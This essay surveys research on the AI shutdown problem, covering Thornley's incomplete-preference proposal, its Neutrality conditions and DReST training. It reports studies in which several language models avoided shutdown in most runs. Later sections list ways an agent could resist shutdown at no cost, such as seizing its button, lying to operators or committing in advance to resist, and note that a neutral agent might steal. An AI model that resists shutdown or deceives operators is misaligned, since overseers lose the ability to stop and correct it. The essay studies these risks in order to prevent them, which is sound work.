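The calculation supports Wentworth's argument that one can't assign preferences to such an AI without including a gap. He noted that the argument relies on counterfactuals, because it compares what the AI would do in situations that differ only in what is at stake. He also said this view of the shutdown problem was new to him, since it explained why a standard maximiser can't behave as desired.

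This doesn't commit him to any particular design. In a later exchange with Thornley, Wentworth distinguished the preferences that a programmer feeds into a decision rule from those that an outsider would infer by assuming that the agent gives something up to get what it prefers. The gap has to appear in the inferred preferences, because an agent could have gaps in the programmed ones and still act as if it cared about the button.

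### Utility functions that do refuse

The calculation assumed that early shutdown has one value. A defender of complete preferences can drop that assumption by describing the outcomes more finely.

One way is to set s at 15 and subtract a penalty from the agent's utility whenever it pays to change its chance of shutdown. Without the penalty, it would gain 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1 by paying to make shutdown more likely when the task is worth 10, and the same by paying to make shutdown less likely when the task is worth 20. A penalty of more than 1 therefore makes it refuse to pay on both days. This agent has complete preferences and maximises expected utility. The first theorem doesn't apply to it because it violates the last premise.

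The required penalty depends on the stakes. If the better task were worth 1,010 instead of 20, the best choice of s would be 510 and the penalty would have to be at least 199. The agent would also have to recognise tampering in every form it could take. Thornley doubts that designers could train an aversion strong and general enough to hold in all circumstances, which is partly why he offers his proposal.

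Another way is to make shutdown worth as much as the agent would have got if it had kept running, which is 10 on one day and 20 on the other. Paying then always loses exactly 1, so the agent refuses. Stuart Armstrong has proposed ways of choosing a utility function that makes an agent indifferent to shutdown. Thornley objects that Armstrong's agents behave as if they were certain that they will never shut down, so they have no reason to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command. They would also make a long-term investment even if they were almost sure to shut down before it paid off. Specifying a utility function also doesn't provide a method for instilling it in an agent.

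Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks something up on a walk and drops it when told to. He thinks the natural explanation distinguishes what the dog wants unconditionally from what it wants given the request. An agent could likewise want to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then want to stop. Such an agent would obey the request, but whether it would also leave the button alone depends on how it compares a future in which someone asks with one in which nobody does.

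The same question arises for *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which makes the robot's preference for shutdown depend on the person's instruction. It ranks considerations *lexicographically*, so that no amount of a lower one can outweigh a higher one. It claims that this solves the shutdown problem, but concedes that such preferences are hard to learn from data. If the higher consideration were only whether the robot obeyed, the robot could obey either instruction perfectly, and the lower consideration, its task, might still give it a reason to influence which instruction it received. To rule this out, the higher consideration would also have to cover such tampering.

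A forum writer gave a more everyday example in May 2026, in reply to the argument that useful AI must maximise utility and is therefore dangerous. A trading program gets a utility of 1 for copying what a profit-seeking trader would do if that is legal, 1 for making no trade if it isn't, and 0 for anything else. The program maximises a utility function and still follows a rule about its own actions. The writer admitted that it is easier to give feedback on profits than on legality, and wasn't sure how to tell whether such a preference would survive as the system became more capable.

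So the behaviour Thornley wants is compatible with a utility function if outcomes include tampering or what the agent would otherwise have achieved. The dispute is then partly an engineering one, about whether a preference against every kind of tampering is easier to train and more likely to hold under pressure than a lack of preference about when shutdown comes.

### What gaps do not secure

An agent with gaps between early and late shutdown won't necessarily refuse to pay to get one rather than the other. Suppose we represent it with many utility functions, one for each value of s, and apply the Caprice Rule. Once the agent knows that the task is worth 10, paying to run on has higher utility under some of those functions, because they set s far below 10, and paying to shut down has higher utility under others. The rule therefore permits either payment.

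Before the agent knows its task, the rule is actually hostile to refusal. Suppose the agent plans to pay for a higher chance of shutdown if the task is worth 10, and for a higher chance of running on if it is worth 20. Compared with refusing both offers, it gains

½[0.4(s − 10) − 1] + ½[0.4(20 − s) − 1] = ½(4 − 2) = 1.

The value of s cancels out, so every function in the set ranks this plan above refusing. The Caprice Rule therefore forbids the agent to refuse in both cases. The overall chance of shutdown stays at one half, and the payments only shift shutdown mostly onto days with the worse task.

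This is a version of the deal between the pizza-sharers, and Wentworth saw that it could arise here. He pictured the agent as two parts, one that prefers the button pressed and one that prefers it unpressed. They could agree to seek a press when the pressed outcome is relatively good and to avoid one when the unpressed outcome is relatively good. Another forum commenter described the same trade as exchanging a 10 per cent chance of A+, 40 per cent of A− and 50 per cent of B for a 40 per cent chance of A+, 10 per cent of A− and 50 per cent of B. The chance of B doesn't change, so an agent with a gap between the A-type outcomes and B has no reason from that gap to object.

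To get refusal, the designer needs a further rule about gambles. In 2023 Petersen summarised the strategy as using gaps to get a condition called Timestep Near-Dominance, then using that condition to get an agent that people can shut down. In a later exchange Thornley used a version called Timestep Dominance. One lottery timestep-dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high conditional on shutdown at each possible time, and higher conditional on shutdown at some time. The agent must then prefer the first lottery, however the two lotteries distribute probability over shutdown times.

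### From shutdown times to gambles

Thornley's 2025 proposal starts from an agent's preferences over *trajectories*, which are the agent's possible lives. A trajectory's length is the time before shutdown. Under *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Improving one of two different-length trajectories never creates a preference between them, however large the improvement, so these gaps are wider than those between teaching and carpentry, which a tenfold rise would close. POST also sorts trajectories into classes by length, so Petersen's Proposition 9 applies.

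An agent in the real world chooses between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley extends POST to these lotteries using Negative Dominance, which Lederman defended, and two other conditions. The agent then has preferences only between *same-length* lotteries, which give positive probability to the same set of lengths. A lottery with a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown and one with a 99 per cent chance are same-length if both also allow late shutdown.

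Thornley gives two reasons to expect that a competent agent with no preference between several lotteries will prefer not to incur costs to shift probability between them. First, in the ice cream shop, it would be strange to let the wheel pick your flavour on Monday, when you could have chosen, and then bribe the man to bias it on Tuesday. Second, training would discourage the bribe. A coffee-fetching robot serves its user equally well with either of two identical cups, but it wastes the user's money if it pays the barista to favour the right-hand cup.

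From these assumptions he derives *Neutrality*, which says that the agent reliably chooses lottery X over a same-length lottery Y if it weakly prefers X given each possible length and strictly prefers X given at least one. Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it shuts down early with probability 0.9, having made one paperclip, and late with probability 0.1, having made three. If it resists, it shuts down early with probability 0.1, having made none, and late with probability 0.9, having made two. Resisting has the higher expected total, 1.8 against 1.2. But allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip given either length, so a neutral agent allows it.

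Neutrality says nothing when one lottery is better given early shutdown and the other given late shutdown, as with most investments. Thornley therefore goes on to derive *Neutrality+*, using transitivity, a weak independence condition and a utility function u for each length l, all on a common scale. For same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent chooses X over Y if

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

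where X_l is what X offers given length l. An expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. A neutral+ agent leaves the probabilities out.

We now apply these conditions to the agent with two tasks. Once it knows that its task is worth 10, refusing gives s if it shuts down early and 10 if it runs on, while paying gives s − 1 and 9. Refusing is better by 1 in both cases, and the same is true if the task is worth 20. Before the agent knows its task, refusing gives s if it shuts down early and an average of 15 if it runs on. Planning to pay gives s − 1 if it shuts down early. If it runs on, it will have the better task nine times out of ten, which is worth 19 on average, or 18 after the payment. Compared with refusing, the plan therefore loses 1 if the agent shuts down early and gains 3 if it runs on.

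| Condition | Before the task is known | After the task is known |
|---|---|---|
| Caprice Rule, one function for each s | forbids refusing in both cases | permits paying |
| POST alone | does not settle the choice | does not settle the choice |
| Timestep Dominance or Neutrality | does not settle the choice | requires refusal |
| Neutrality+, equal scales | prefers the plan to pay | requires refusal |

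The entry for Neutrality+ in the middle column depends on how the designer scales utilities at each shutdown time. If utilities at early shutdown counted more than three times as much as those at late shutdown, the agent would reject the plan to pay.

The gaps matter less directly than the debate over single runs might suggest. Thornley argues that competent agents, once deployed, will always choose between same-length lotteries, because an agent that gave some length zero probability and updated on evidence in the usual way could never learn that it had been wrong. Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences over same-length lotteries, so in deployment its preferences over its available options contain no gaps. The gaps matter in training, where they lead the agent to ignore the probabilities of different lengths later on.

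A designer who wanted an agent with complete preferences could have one, but it wouldn't maximise expected utility. It would behave like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down. A designer could try to produce the same behaviour by giving an ordinary maximiser that false belief, but Thornley thinks this would be riskier, because the agent might discover the truth or distort its other beliefs to protect the false one. His agent can know that it could influence its shutdown. The single-run test holds an agent's real beliefs fixed, so an observer can't explain the choices of Thornley's agent by attributing the false belief to it.

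### Commitments, free resistance and recklessness

Thornley acknowledges the problem in the middle column of the table. An agent that will refuse to pay after either piece of news may still want to commit beforehand to paying. Writers on the shutdown problem call this *managing the news*. In his example, the agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin lands on heads. These preferences violate Independence, and he concedes that the threat of exploitation might give the agent a reason to change them.

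Thornley expects little trouble in practice, because the agent must be able to bind itself or some other machine, and this uses up resources. In the example with two tasks, committing stops being attractive once each payment is more than 2. But an ordinary maximiser with s at 15 would also refuse on both days if each payment were 2 or more, so in this case a payment large enough to deter commitments would make the gaps unnecessary.

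He adds that a neutral agent will commit itself in the cheapest way available, even if that makes it likely that people will notice and turn it off. In one of his cases, the agent builds the robot openly rather than secretly to save half a dollar, although this raises the chance of immediate shutdown from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. If the agent can commit cheaply and secretly, it will probably commit to shutting itself down at once on all but the very best news, and this would do little harm.

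Neutrality prevents resistance only when resisting would require the AI to give something up. The forum commenter who described the trade between A+ and A− doubted that resisting always would. An AI whose operators leave it idle could use the spare time to seize its button. One drawing up a long-term plan could divert some computing power from the plan and lose nothing unless it survived long enough for the plan to matter. Lying to the operators may take fewer resources than collecting true data. A button that needs maintenance will fail if the AI does nothing.

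Thornley replies that an agent could almost always put the resources it uses for resistance towards its goals instead. He accepts some exceptions. A paperclip-maker might put its factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the best site, but it wouldn't do so in order to block the button, and people could install several buttons. An agent might also take its survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to achieve more if it survives, but Thornley thinks it would put very few resources into resisting. He also suggests training agents to dislike resistance, since even a weak and patchy aversion would give them a reason not to resist in more situations.

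This last suggestion raises both opening objections again. If an agent is allowed to choose at random among its undominated options, it may sometimes resist shutdown when resisting requires no sacrifice. A tie-breaker in favour of allowing shutdown would prevent this, as would a small penalty for resisting in the agent's utilities. Neither has to outweigh large stakes, because the agent's neutrality already stops it from sacrificing anything to change when it shuts down.

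Neutrality can also make an agent less useful. Thornley describes an agent that can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. If it survives to the next step, it will make another $100. Theft almost guarantees early shutdown, so the user's expected gain is about $3, compared with $100 from honest work. But theft brings in $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so a neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that people can shut it down and retrain it to dislike theft. Thorstad is less willing to accept such losses, arguing that the technical solutions impose a high "safety tax" on performance and that the evidence for catastrophic resistance is not yet strong enough to justify it.

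### Training an agent to choose at random

Unlike most of the utility functions above, Thornley's proposal came with a training method. Standard reinforcement learning is poorly suited to producing gaps. When an agent can always tell which state it is in, some deterministic policy is optimal, and an agent that settles on that policy chooses as if its preferences were complete. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, therefore introduced *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. It lowers the reward when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, and the agent can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before.

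A simplified case shows why this encourages randomness. An agent plays twice, and each time it chooses to shut down early or late. It earns 1 for the first play. For the second, it earns 1 if it changes its choice and 0.9 if it repeats it. An agent that always makes the same choice earns 1.9 in total. One that tosses a fair coin each time repeats its choice half the time, so it earns 1.95 on average. Alternating would earn 2, but an agent can't alternate if it doesn't know which play it is on.

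Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves from square to square, and scored them on two measures. An agent is USEFUL insofar as it pursues its goal effectively given each trajectory length, and NEUTRAL insofar as it chooses randomly between lengths. Entropy is a natural way to score neutrality. With two lengths, it is 1 bit if the agent picks each half the time, about 0.47 bits if it picks one nine times out of ten, and 0 if it always picks the same one. The agents learned to be both USEFUL and NEUTRAL. In the version published in 2025, they called this "some initial evidence" that the method could work for advanced agents.

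*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the method beyond these simple cases to deep reinforcement-learning agents and fine-tuned language models. It reports that agents trained with a DReST reward generalize to being NEUTRAL and USEFUL. This is better evidence than the gridworlds gave that designers can train the trait into the kinds of system people use. But Thornley's argument only starts from random choice between lengths. It still needs the step from the ice cream shop example to conclude that an agent won't give anything up to postpone its shutdown.

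The DReST reward also complicates the contrast between gaps and utility functions. It gives every series of plays a number, so it ranks all the series completely. The agent that earns the most reward chooses at random within each play. It therefore seems to have a gap if the outcome is a single play, but it maximises a number if the outcome is the whole series.

One play can't show whether an agent is NEUTRAL, because an agent that always shuts down early and one that tosses a coin could both shut down early in that play. Over ten plays, an agent that tosses a fair coin has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of shutting down early every time. An even split could still come from an agent that values the two lengths equally, so the tester also has to run the small-improvement test, which slightly raises what the agent can earn at one of the lengths.

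Tests of language models need the same kind of comparison. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Instructing them to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. A single run in which a model kept working could therefore reflect a preference for avoiding shutdown or confusion about which instruction took priority. Only runs with different instructions could distinguish these explanations.

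*ShutdownMod* (2026) makes such comparisons easier by letting testers apply different interventions to the same recorded situation. It inserts a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents at work, and the agent can check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. The paper also analyses the reasons agents give for not complying, such as prioritising the task, and how easily they can tell that they are being tested. An agent that recognises the test may behave differently elsewhere, even if the tester collects many runs.

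A tester could use the same approach to look for the policy in the shutdown example. The agent would face the same offers many times from the same starting point, with the task worth 10 in some runs and 20 in others. If it refused every time, no fixed value of shutdown would explain its choices, but a penalty for tampering still could. To distinguish a neutral agent from one with a limited penalty, the tester would have to keep raising the value of the task, because the penalised agent would eventually accept an offer while the neutral agent would keep refusing.
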